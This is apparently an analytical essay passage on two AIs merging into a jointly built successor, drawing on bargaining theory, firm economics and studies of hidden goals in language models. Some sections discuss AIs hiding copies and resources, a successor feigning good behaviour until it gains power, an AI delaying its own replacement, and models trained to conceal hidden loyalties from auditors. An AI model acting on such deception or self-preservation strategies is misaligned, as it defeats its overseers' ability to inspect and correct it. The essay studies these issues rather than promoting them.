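This agrees with what Fearon found for territory that is itself a source of military strength. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed. Fearon reports that such a war can happen only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in the odds of winning. Computing power and factories are easy to transfer in small portions, but the owner of a single decisive weapon, which is hard to divide,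 could wreck the procedure by keeping it until last.

None of this protects B if A has hidden a flaw in the successor. Every resource B transfers would then strengthen A, and transferring them in small steps would only delay the discovery. Starting the successor with few resources allows a trial period, but a successor with secret goals would have good reason to behave well until it controlled more resources.

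### Shutting down

If the AIs are supposed to shut down at the same time, each is tempted to wait for the other to go first. The temptation is small if the transfer is complete, because an AI that stays on with 1 unit can hardly threaten a successor that holds 99.

Hidden reserves and copies are a greater problem. A can prove that it has erased one copy of itself, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. A can also profit without attacking anyone. If it has hidden 20 units, it can use them for its own goals while the successor keeps serving those goals with everything else. A and B could instruct the successor to reduce a party's weight if it finds undeclared resources. This deters cheating to the extent that the successor is good at searching, so the party that hides things best has the advantage.

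### Reading goals from a neural network

The parties also need to know what goals to put into the successor. Critics object that a neural network's goals may be inseparable from the rest of it. Defenders reply that AIs with separable goals would outcompete the others by merging, but this is a prediction about AIs that nobody has built. Research on existing models gives a better idea of how hard it is to extract a network's goals.

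One approach is to ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and had them choose the one they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility m and a variance v, and adjusted these numbers until the formula

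$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

matched the choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The larger the model, the better a utility function described its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

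So B could estimate A's utility function without examining its network's internals. The researchers also trained a model to adopt the preferences of a citizen assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios, which is a modest precedent for training combined goals into one system. But the models in these experiments had nothing to gain by lying about their preferences, whereas in a merger A would know that its answers determine what it gets.

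B could instead watch what A does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that no established method reliably identifies an AI agent's goals. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a target square. In one version, they added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. An observer who didn't know the assigned goal might have concluded that collecting keys was one of the model's goals.

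The researchers also trained probes, small programs that look for specific information in a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the target, and plans several moves long. This is progress, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had set the goal. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trains models to report their own hidden objectives, notes that a simple probe can detect whether a model has a misaligned objective but can't identify that objective.

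In the most relevant test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an investigator, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

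| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter the network's internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behavior. The best tool led to success in 86.6 percent of runs when the model had learned the behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. That tool hardly helped when the model had learned from examples and received the stronger training.

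A more capable investigator would presumably do better, but A would also hide things better than these models did. If B relied on such an audit, it would often miss a secret goal even with ten guesses.

The results strengthen Dai's case for joint construction. The investigator never saw how its targets had been trained, and B would be in the same position if it inspected an existing rival. With a jointly built successor, A and B would both see all the training data, and material that teaches a secret loyalty is easier to find in the data than in the finished network. B would still face the original difficulty with the data that describe A's goals, because these have to come from A, an existing AI whose training B didn't watch.

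### When one party is much weaker

Building a successor jointly works best when the two AIs are equally capable. Gatlen argues that a lead of a few months could make one AI far more intelligent than the other, and that the weaker one then couldn't tell whether the stronger was deceiving it about the successor. He compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognize a bad car offer less for every car. The weaker AI would similarly demand more from the bargain to make up for the risk, possibly more than the stronger one is willing to give. He still thinks the weaker AI would probably be worth bargaining with, because it might, for example, persuade a government to bomb the other's data centers.

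The stronger AI could partly solve this by writing a formal proof that the successor does what the two agreed. The weaker AI could then check the proof line by line, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But a proof only establishes what it states, so somebody would first have to express "serves both parties' goals with these weights" as a precise property of a neural network. The weaker AI would also have to understand that statement well enough to notice a loophole.

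The Löbian obstacle, a result from logic, also limits how far A and B can trust a successor. In the simplest formal models, an agent that trusts only what it can prove can fully trust a successor only if the successor reasons with weaker mathematical principles than its own. A and B want a successor at least as capable as themselves, so they would probably have to accept less than complete proof.

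Even two equally capable and honest AIs might not know how to build a successor that keeps the goals they give it. This is the alignment problem, which human developers haven't solved either. Gatlen gives a 7.4 percent chance that the leading AI in the scenario could solve it well enough within the month the story allows, and suspects that such an AI would delay its own replacement. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar point with an economic model. A paperclip maximizer would have the same problem controlling a more powerful AI that humans have controlling the paperclip maximizer, so under some conditions it will choose not to create one.

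Any AI that wants to improve itself has to solve mostly the same technical problem, but in a merger each AI builds the successor alongside a rival that has a reason to sabotage the work. A and B could agree to a truce until they know how to align a successor, but the balance of power between them might shift while they wait.

### A lottery over which AI to delete

Because of these obstacles, Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might skip the successor and draw lots to decide which of them to delete. He supposes that open conflict would have a 50 percent chance of destroying both, while the stronger AI would have a 40 percent chance of winning and the weaker a 10 percent chance. The lottery keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between their chances of winning and removes the chance of mutual destruction. The last column shows the outcomes if the stronger AI would attack after losing the draw but the weaker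 one would accept a loss.

| Outcome | Open conflict | Lottery, both comply | Lottery, stronger AI reneges if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI takes control | 40% | 80% | 88% |
| Weaker AI takes control | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% | 10% |

If both agents comply with the lottery, each doubles its chance of taking control. Nobody has to extract goals from a neural network or align a new AI, since the winner is an agent that already exists. The agents give up the gains from serving both goals at once, but there may be few such gains if the goals are all-or-nothing.

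The third column shows Dai's die roll again. If the weaker AI expects the stronger one to renege, the weaker AI's chance of taking control falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, and it would rather fight. Gatlen recognizes this problem and asks how the AIs, with no more powerful third party to enforce the result, could guarantee a deletion without giving either one the means to destroy the other early.

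The two AIs might instead build an enforcer that only draws a random number and erases the loser. It would be far simpler than a successor with its own goals, so both sides could check it much more easily. But it could erase only the copies within its reach, and the stronger AI would be better able to keep a copy elsewhere.

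## When merging beats trading under a contract

A merger is hard to build and check, and A and B could cooperate without one by keeping their separate goals and resources and signing a contract. In his 2008 message, Dai compared the overhead costs of the two arrangements. Trading partners have to bargain, enforce their contracts and forgo some good deals because each hides information from the other. Corporations that merge avoid some of this but take on agency costs, the costs of keeping managers loyal to the owners. Dai thought merging AIs would avoid these lasting costs because they need to check the successor only once.

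### Why one firm doesn't own everything

The comparison belongs to a line of economics that began with *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), which asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Coase answered that using a market is costly because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. This is especially useful when the employer can't yet tell what it will need.

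Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that organizing costs and mistakes increase as a firm grows, particularly if its activities are far apart or very different. In his view, the telephone makes firms larger only if it lowers the cost of managing more than the cost of trading. Similarly, AI won't necessarily favor mergers over contracts, because it may make contracts cheaper to write and monitor as well as making mergers possible.

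The economist Oliver Williamson worked out which transactions firms are better off bringing in-house. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009), starts from the fact that no complex contract covers everything. These gaps matter most when the partners have invested in assets that would be worth much less elsewhere and something unforeseen happens while the stakes are high. Each partner can then exploit the other's dependence, so common ownership has the advantage. By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 tests of the theory, with broadly favorable results.

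Common ownership has its own drawbacks, though. Williamson argues that when a buyer takes over its supplier, nobody can enforce a promise by the buyer to interfere only when this increases their joint profit. The buyer controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, while the supplier's managers no longer own the equipment and have less reason to take care of it. If the promise could be enforced, the combined firm should never do worse than two separate firms, and by repeating the argument one could conclude that a single firm should own everything.

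Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. A publisher that buys the press takes this control from the printer. The printer can then claim less of any later profit, so it has less reason to put effort into the business beforehand.

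These limits on the size of firms come from people who keep their own interests after a merger. If A and B shut down and the successor cares only about the agreed sum, it has no reason to falsify accounts or neglect equipment. Williamson's solution to the puzzle of the single giant firm then no longer applies, which leaves Dai's prediction that a society of AIs will merge into one. The comparison with firms fits better if A and B continue as running copies or keep reserves, because they then resemble managers with interests of their own. The successor could also need checking again if it redesigns itself, since A and B inspected only the first version.

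### Purple paperclips

Suppose A wants red paperclips and B wants blue ones. Each values a paperclip of its favorite color at 1 point and one of the other's color at 0, but a purple paperclip is worth 0.8 points to each. They have enough resources to make 100 paperclips. If they split the resources evenly and each makes its favorite color, each gets 50 points. If they make only purple paperclips, each gets 80.

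A successor would make purple paperclips as long as neither party had more than 0.8 of the total weight. But a contract that obliges A and B to make purple paperclips with their own 50 units also gives each of them 80 points. If enforcing the contract took no resources, merging would add nothing. The gain from merging therefore comes entirely from using fewer resources on enforcement, and the table shows why enforcement matters. The first number in each cell is A's points, and the second is B's.

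| | B makes purple | B makes blue |
|---|---|---|
| A makes purple | 80, 80 | 40, 90 |
| A makes red | 90, 40 | 50, 50 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more points by making red paperclips. B has the same incentive, so without enforcement both end up with 50.

Now suppose 100 new units arrive every year and enforcing the contract uses 5 of them. Each party gets 76 points a year, still far more than 50. If building and checking a successor uses 40 units once and nothing afterward, the merger breaks even with the contract after eight years.

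A and B may not need an enforcer. If each makes purple paperclips only as long as the other does, a party that cheats gains 10 points this year and loses 30 in every later year. An agent would lose by cheating even if it valued next year's points half as much as this year's. This arrangement works only if each can see what the other produces and neither can seize everything at once.

### Conditions that favor each arrangement

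The gain in this example comes from purple paperclips being a shared good, which benefits both parties at once. If a purple paperclip were worth only 0.4 points to each agent, A and B would do better to divide the resources and make red and blue paperclips. An ordinary border that both respected would be enough for that.

Merging has an advantage when something unexpected turns up. Suppose someone discovers a reddish purple that is worth 0.95 points to A and 0.75 to B. Switching would raise A's total from 80 to 95 and lower B's from 80 to 75. A successor with equal weights would switch because the combined total rises. Under the contract, B can insist on ordinary purple, and A would lose by compensating B with blue paperclips. Bringing B back up to 80 points would require making 20 of the 100 paperclips blue, leaving A with 76 points instead of 80.

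If later discoveries are as likely to favor B as A, such vetoes leave both worse off. Each expects 85 points from a successor that accepts every such discovery, but only 80 from a contract that blocks them all. A and B could write a clause requiring them to accept any change that raises the combined total, but they would then have to report honestly how much they value each new color. A successor already has both utility functions, so it can decide cases that no clause mentions.

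Irreversibility can favor either arrangement. If one betrayal could destroy B or give A permanent control, B can't rely on punishing A the following year, so a secure merger is more attractive. But a merger is irreversible too once the originals have shut down. If A and B are unsure whether they have described their goals correctly, a one-year contract lets them find out and limits the damage from a mistake.

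A merger also removes an independent check. Under a contract, if one agent goes wrong, the other can still notice and perhaps repair the damage. In the purple example, a 10 percent chance that the successor has a hidden flaw and makes nothing useful is as bad for the parties as spending 10 of every 100 units on enforcement.

### Law instead of shared values

A contract between two agents strong enough to destroy each other needs some outside support, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks law could provide it. In *Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compares choosing future robots with choosing a country to live in. Most people would look for a country where they could prosper without fear of theft or violence, and would hardly care how its inhabitants answered a survey about values. He argues that if robots get what they want mainly through voluntary trade, what they want matters little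 compared with having a law that everyone accepts.

In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why the strong might obey such a law. Almost any group in a society could gang up on a smaller one and take its property, but organizing this takes a lot of effort. It would also make the next attack easier, so members of the winning coalition would have to fear being next. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are safer still, since they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest another victim. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* adds that this arrangement lasts only as long as a majority, measured by power rather than headcount, stays committed to it.

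Another response, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, agrees with Hanson about people who each want the same thing for themselves, since wanting the same thing doesn't make them care about each other. But two agents that want the same outcome for the world can do much better than they would by trading. If A and B both wanted red paperclips, each would get 100 points from the 100 units, compared with 80 under either the contract or the merger. A merger can't achieve this because it doesn't give A and B the same values.

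In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies to Hanson that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use law to keep peace among themselves. Preserving today's legal institutions for them to use would therefore probably be futile. The reply is strongest against Hanson's point about fear. Members of a coalition normally have to worry that their allies will turn on them next, but AIs that have merged into one agent no longer have separate allies to fear. AIs outside the merger would still have good reason to defend the law, but their success would depend on how much power they had.

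Dai's argument also requires merging to take few resources. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett agrees that AIs will coordinate well but expects this ability to grow gradually, starting from AIs that can't merge at all. Power would then also concentrate gradually, and people could notice the harm and respond before it became extreme. He also expects law and compromise to remain useful among agents of unequal strength, because they usually take fewer resources than war.

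Gradual progress could still end in a sudden change. Over ten years, the contract for purple paperclips costs 50 units, so A and B would switch from the contract to merging if the cost of merging fell from 51 units to 49. Barnett's argument is more convincing for a world of many AIs, which would switch at different times, than for two AIs that control nearly everything.

### Would a committee turn into a single agent?

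If A and B sign a contract that neither can change without the other's consent, they form a committee in which each member has a veto. AI alignment researchers debate whether such a committee tends to become a single agent with one utility function.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a group can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. In his example, one member of a committee wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can exploit the committee through a cycle of trades, since it accepts only changes that hurt neither member. But no utility function describes its choices. An agent that valued the two pizzas equally would switch for any small bonus, whereas the committee may still refuse. Wentworth thinks markets behave like this too, because what a market does depends on how wealth is distributed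 among its traders, and they never agree to redistribute it.

He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members of a committee gain by signing away some of their vetoes, and that the committee then becomes a utility maximizer. They imagine two people, John and David, with the following utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
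| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they receive only one offer, which is equally likely to be either swap. Giving up both vetoes would raise John's expected utility from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

If offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are three times as common as the other kind, David would lose by giving up his veto completely. The contract can instead remove his veto with probability 1/3. They then end up with anchovy just as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. John's expected utility rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

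Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge as a weak point that John and David consider only the next swap when they use their vetoes, yet look far ahead when they sign the contract. Another is that the two may disagree about which offers are likely. There may then be no probabilities that suit both, although they might be able to bet on the offers instead.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AIs that don't resist shutdown, objects that a farsighted committee doesn't need to rank every pair of options. It only has to avoid a sequence of trades when another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for one. John would then accept anchovy if he knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow. Wentworth answers that real agents don't know which offers are coming, and Thornley replies that they can plan with probabilities. *Invulnerable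 Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports Thornley with theorems on how agents can keep incomplete preferences without choosing a plan that is worse by their own standards. A commenter on Petersen's article suspects that agents following the proposal still complete their preferences, but at the start.

Thornley's point means that A and B's committee doesn't have to become one agent in every respect. A and B can leave options unranked if no useful plan depends on those options. But if they expect a series of new colors, the plan that gives each of them 85 points requires both to give up their vetoes over those colors. They can find this plan through foresight alone, but something still has to hold B to it, because B would gain 5 points by using its veto when the reddish purple arrives.

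### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks intelligent agents may remain coalitions. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain over how the agent develops. No outside authority enforces their bargains, and a later, wiser version of the agent may have to give up a lot to keep its predecessors' promises. Ngo hopes it would keep them anyway, because an agent that breaks its past selves' promises can hardly expect its future selves to keep its own. He calls the idea speculative. He also worries that a coalition will become dysfunctional, as large organizations often do, if every subagent has a say in every decision, and he suggests giving each one a clearly limited area of responsibility.

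In 2025 Ngo proposed that agents joining forces should bargain over a decision procedure instead of a weighted sum of their utility functions. A good procedure rewards honesty, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. For more complex agents, he suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to decide whose plan to follow, and votes to settle values. Each party keeps some control over problems nobody foresaw, so each depends less on having chosen the right weights at the start.

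The main objection is that A and B want to reach the Pareto frontier, but a procedure can leave them short of it. If A divides the 100 units into two piles and B chooses one, each gets 50 units and makes its own color. Ngo also discusses random ballot voting, which picks one vote at random and follows it. If A votes for red and B for blue, each can expect 50 points. If both switch to purple, each gets 80, and Ngo expects voters to make such compromises. But if B votes for purple while A still votes for red, A can expect 90 points and B only 40. These are the same payoffs as in the unenforced contract, so coalition members still need a way to hold each other to their deals.

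## Regret, renegotiation and coalitions

A merger that both parties wanted when they signed can look bad to one of them later. In Critch and Russell's cake example, Bob in effect bets Alice that the cake is green. If it turns out to be red, he gets nothing and would rather have half the cake, even though he accepted this risk. *Servant of Many Masters* suggests that spelling out such bets could make a contract easier to agree on, but only if both sides still honor it once they know who has won.

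### When the losing party wants out

Alice has no reason to release Bob from the deal, so he can escape it only by force. After each observation, the robot maximizes a weighted sum of their updated expected utilities. As long as both weights are positive, its remaining plan is still Pareto-optimal by their updated beliefs, so any change that helps Bob hurts Alice. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the policy leaves no further bet that both would want.

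If A and B shut down when they merge, neither can use force afterward. The successor doesn't regret its original plan either, because that plan is still the best one under its updated weights. But if the successor is a coalition of bargaining subagents, as Ngo proposes, the subagent that represents the losing side may want to renegotiate.

Critch and Russell leave open what happens when the original parties keep some control. Suppose A and B have linear utilities, and either can still start a war that is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1.

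| Agreement | A's units in state 1 | A's units in state 2 | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 58 | 58 | 58 | 42 |
| Bet everything | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Largest bet that neither would break | 68 | 48 | 66 | 50 |

The full bet looks best if both agents honor it, but the loser gets nothing and would rather fight, so it leads to war in both states. A and B can foresee this, so they have to limit the bet until the loser gets as much as it could expect from war. Because the loser keeps some control, A expects 24 units less, and B 40 less, than if the full bet were honored.

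Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, survey models of such agreements. One, by the economists Habis and Herings, assumes that nobody can make a binding promise before the state is known. An agreement must then pass two tests. First, once the state is known, no group can do better on its own. Second, before the state is known, no group can find another agreement that passes the first test and that all its members prefer. The limited bet in the last row passes both tests.

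The parties can also agree in advance on how to adjust the deal. The survey describes a rule that shrinks every member's share in the same proportion when a group turns out to have less than it promised. If the successor ends up with 80 units instead of 100, A's 58 units become 46.4. That is less than war was worth to A, so the rule prevents war only if the shortfall also makes war less attractive.

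### Three parties and the empty core

With three parties, an agreement can be unstable even if nobody learns anything new. Suppose A, B and a third AI, C, are competing for 100 units, and any two of them can take everything from the third without losses. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A now has nothing, so it offers C 50, which leaves B with nothing, and the bidding can go on forever.

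Economists describe this with the core, the set of divisions under which no group could get more for its members by acting alone. For a division to be in the core here, each pair must get at least 100 units:

$$x_A + x_B \ge 100, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 100, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 100$$

Adding these up counts every agent twice, so the three together would need at least 150 units. They have only 100, so the core is empty. If an attack by two agents on the third destroyed at least a third of the units, each pair could get at most 66.7, and an equal split would be in the core.

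The core is also nonempty if one party is indispensable, but the division is then very lopsided. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) models countries dividing the gains from reaching a joint target, and shows that the core gives the whole surplus to the indispensable countries. If A can win with either partner but B and C can't win together, A gets all 100 units, because if B got anything, A and C could drop B and split its share.

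An empty core doesn't prevent agreements. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played almost exactly this game in groups of three. Any two players could agree on a split of 12 points, which became final after they held it for ten seconds. Even so, 57.8 percent of the agreements included all three players. The experiment also shows that the result can be arbitrary. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some to the others as AIs, and in mixed groups these players earned about 18 percent less.

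An irreversible merger would end the bidding, as the ten-second rule did, because once A and B have become one agent, C has nobody left to bid for. This gives A and B a reason to merge quickly. The safest way to merge, transferring resources in small steps, protects A and B from each other but gives C more time to outbid one of them.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi found that two agents can lose by merging before they bargain with a third. Suppose that A, B and C must all agree on how to split 100 units before anyone gets anything. Under the Nash solution, each gets 33.3 units. If A and B merge first, the merged agent and C get 50 each, which leaves A and B with 25 each. C gains 16.7 units without doing anything. A and B lose because they had two vetoes as separate agents and have only one after merging.

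The effect grows with the number of agents. If k out of n equal agents fuse, their combined share falls from k/n to

$$\frac{1}{n-k+1}$$

With ten agents, nine that merge get 50 units together instead of 90, and the one that stays out gets 50 instead of 10. Every agent would therefore like the others to merge while it waits. Unless all the agents merge at once, this is a problem for Dai's prediction that a society of AIs will merge until one is left.

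Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, derive the same result from a version of the Nash solution in which a coalition's preferences combine those of its members. They also show that a coalition can benefit its members when, unlike in pure bargaining, some parties can gain without everyone's consent. Upmann and Müller (2013) find a similar pattern in a model of labor unions. At least one of two groups of workers does better with its own union than with a joint one, and sometimes both do. The employer's profits are lower when it faces two unions, which the paper gives as the reason employers oppose such splits.

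Added strength can outweigh the paradox. Suppose a war among A, B and C would leave 80 units and each has an equal chance of winning them, so war is worth 26.7 units to each. Peace saves 20 units, and each gets 33.3 under the Nash solution. If A and B fuse and would beat C with probability p, they get 80p + 10 units together:

- At p = 0.67, which adds nothing to their separate chances, they get 31.7 units each.
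- At p = 0.71, they break even.
- At p = 0.8, they get 37 units each.

The paradox affects only the 20 units that peace saves. Fusing reduces A and B's combined share of these units from 13.3 to 10, so they benefit from fusing if it makes war worth at least 3.4 units more to them. They need less extra strength if a war would be less destructive.

Fusing also helps agents that would otherwise compete to serve the same partner. Suppose C can produce 100 units with the help of either A or B, and A and B can produce nothing without C. A and B then undercut each other until C keeps everything. If they fuse, C has to bargain with their successor, and they get 25 units each instead of nothing. *Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading* (2014) finds such a gain when the owners of wireless access points bargain with one mobile network, and in its model all the owners end up in a single group. So A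 and B should fuse if C needs only one of them, but stay separate if C needs both.

### The order of mergers

Because of the paradox, the final weights depend on who merges first. The table uses the case where all three must agree, with square-root utilities.

| Order | Units for A, B, C | Weights for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A and B first, then C | 25, 25, 50 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.41 |
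| B and C first, then A | 50, 25, 25 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 |

The successor's goal has the same form in every row. If A and B merge into a weighted sum and their successor later merges with C, the result is a weighted sum of all three utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* notes that its theorem extends to players who combine one after another in any order. The order matters only because it changes the bargaining over the weights.

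With four agents the differences are larger. If they join one at a time, the two founders get 12.5 units each, the third agent gets 25 and the last gets 50. If they form two pairs that then merge, each agent gets 25. But in the model of mobile networks, an owner that bargains last gets its worst possible payoff.

### Rules for three or more parties

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by giving each agent the average of what it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the game where any two agents can take everything, the second to join adds 100 units and the others add nothing, so each agent gets 33.3. If a pair can take everything only when it includes C, C gets 66.7 and the others get 16.7 each.

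*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which is about paying creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content, lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines: it distributes the whole total, treats equivalent agents equally, isn't affected by adding an agent that contributes nothing, and adds up consistently when games are combined. These properties don't make it stable. In the majority game, it gives each pair of agents 66.7 units, though any pair could take 100. The paper therefore prefers the least core, which minimizes the strongest incentive any group has to leave. In this game the least core also gives an equal split, so two agents can still gain 33.3 units together by excluding the third.

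An equal split may survive if the agents consider how others would respond to a new deal. Suppose A proposes that it and B leave C out and take 50 units each. C can counter by offering B 55 and keeping 45, which leaves A with nothing. The bargaining set, also covered in Grabisch and Lorenzini's survey, contains the divisions for which every such objection can be countered, and it is never empty. This reasoning assumes that A is cautious enough not to start a round of bidding it could lose.

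The Shapley value is always in the core of a convex game, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Games among AI agents often won't be convex. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) assumes that agents contribute less as the group grows, because their skills overlap. It leaves open when its game has a nonempty core.

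*The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) addresses the joint-bargaining paradox by letting agents keep their individual chances to make proposals after they join a coalition. This gives a Shapley value that weights each coalition by its size. If A and B fuse and all three must agree, their successor counts as two agents and gets 66.7 units, so they lose nothing. The paradox disappears in all convex games. But the rule requires a reliable count of the original agents, and an AI that can copy itself could claim to be several.

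Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the Nash solution to cases where groups of agents can leave and bargain separately. Their rule maximizes the product of the agents' gains among the divisions that no group would reject, and a group can threaten to leave only for the division that the same rule would give it. Suppose each pair could get 80 units alone and all three agents together could get 100, so that the core is empty. Under their rule, a pair that left would split its 80 units evenly, so it leaves only if both members now have less than 40. No pair would therefore reject a division of 40, 40 and 20. Vohra and Ray prove that the whole group can reach an agreement that no smaller group would reject whenever units are freely transferable, the whole group can get at least as much as any two separate groups combined, and agents keep the same relative bargaining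 weights in every group.

The restriction on threats might not hold for AIs that can merge. The agent with 20 units could offer one of the others 41 and keep 39. Vohra and Ray rule out this offer because the pair would return to an even split after leaving. But two AIs could make the offer credible by building a successor whose weights fix the division at 41 and 39.

Their result also fails when a group's choices affect outsiders. In one of their examples, three countries can cooperate to reduce pollution. If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth 10.39 in total, but each country would get 3.50 by leaving while the other two keep cooperating. Keeping all three in would take 10.49, so one leaves. C might likewise stay out of a merger if A and B's successor would make purple paperclips that C also values.

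Experiments with AI agents have so far tested a weaker kind of stability. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which language models, now several generations old, sorted themselves into teams. With standard prompts, 41.8 percent of the results were Nash-stable, meaning that no single agent would rather switch teams or work alone. Prompts that guided the models through a comparison of possible teams raised this to 73.2 percent. Each agent judged a team by its value per member, so the models chose partners without bargaining over shares. Nash stability also doesn't rule out several agents gaining by leaving together. In the majority game with equal shares, a team of all three is Nash-stable because no agent gains by leaving alone, yet any two would gain by leaving as a pair.

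## Bargaining between moral theories inside one agent

A person who doesn't know which moral theory is true faces much the same problem as A and B. The theories imply that she should take different actions, and she can take only one. Her credence in each theory (how probable she thinks it is) has the same role as strength or resources in a bargain between agents.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, linguine with clams a little less and lentil curry least. She divides her credence among four views:

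- Only human welfare matters (40 percent), so she should order the pie.
- The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams (30 percent), so she should order the linguine.
- The welfare of all animals matters (10 percent), so she should order the curry.
- Eating pork is always wrong (20 percent), so she may order the linguine or the curry.

If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she orders the pie, although she is 60 percent sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Both methods ignore how bad a wrong choice would be under each view. On the first view, it means only a slightly less enjoyable dinner, but on the others it can mean killing an animal that matters or breaking an absolute rule.

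### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what they decide.

Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51 percent of the delegates would decide everything. The delegates therefore believe that a lottery will choose the action, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw. If she gives 90 percent credence to egoism and 10 percent to total utilitarianism, Bostrom expects her to live mostly for herself but perhaps donate part of her income to research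 on threats to humanity's survival.

Newberry and Ord adopt the same scheme and call the voting rule proportional chances voting. They think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because 60 of its 100 delegates oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine and nobody strongly opposes the curry. This is a reasonable guess, but they don't derive it, since they don't specify how the delegates bargain.

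A and B couldn't use the sham lottery. Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would eventually realize it was fake, whereas imaginary delegates are stipulated not to know.

### How a theory held at 1 percent can take over

The parliament's main rival is the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. With credences p₁ and p₂ in two theories, the person picks the option x with the highest value of

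$$p_1 V_1(x) + p_2 V_2(x)$$

where V₁ and V₂ measure choiceworthiness. This is the successor's weighted sum with credences as weights, and it has the same difficulty with scales. Somebody has to decide how breaking an absolute rule against pork compares with a loss of welfare.

Even if the theories share a scale, the sum can give an improbable theory complete control. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor who can support a malaria charity or a mission that, according to a religion she hardly believes in, saves souls from eternal damnation. Suppose she has 99 percent credence in a secular theory on which the charity is worth 1 and the mission 0, and 1 percent credence in the religious view, on which the charity is worth 0 and the mission 1 million. The expected choiceworthiness of the charity is 0.99 and that of the mission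 is 10,000, so she gives everything to the mission. She would do the same if the mission were worth anything more than 99 on the religious view.

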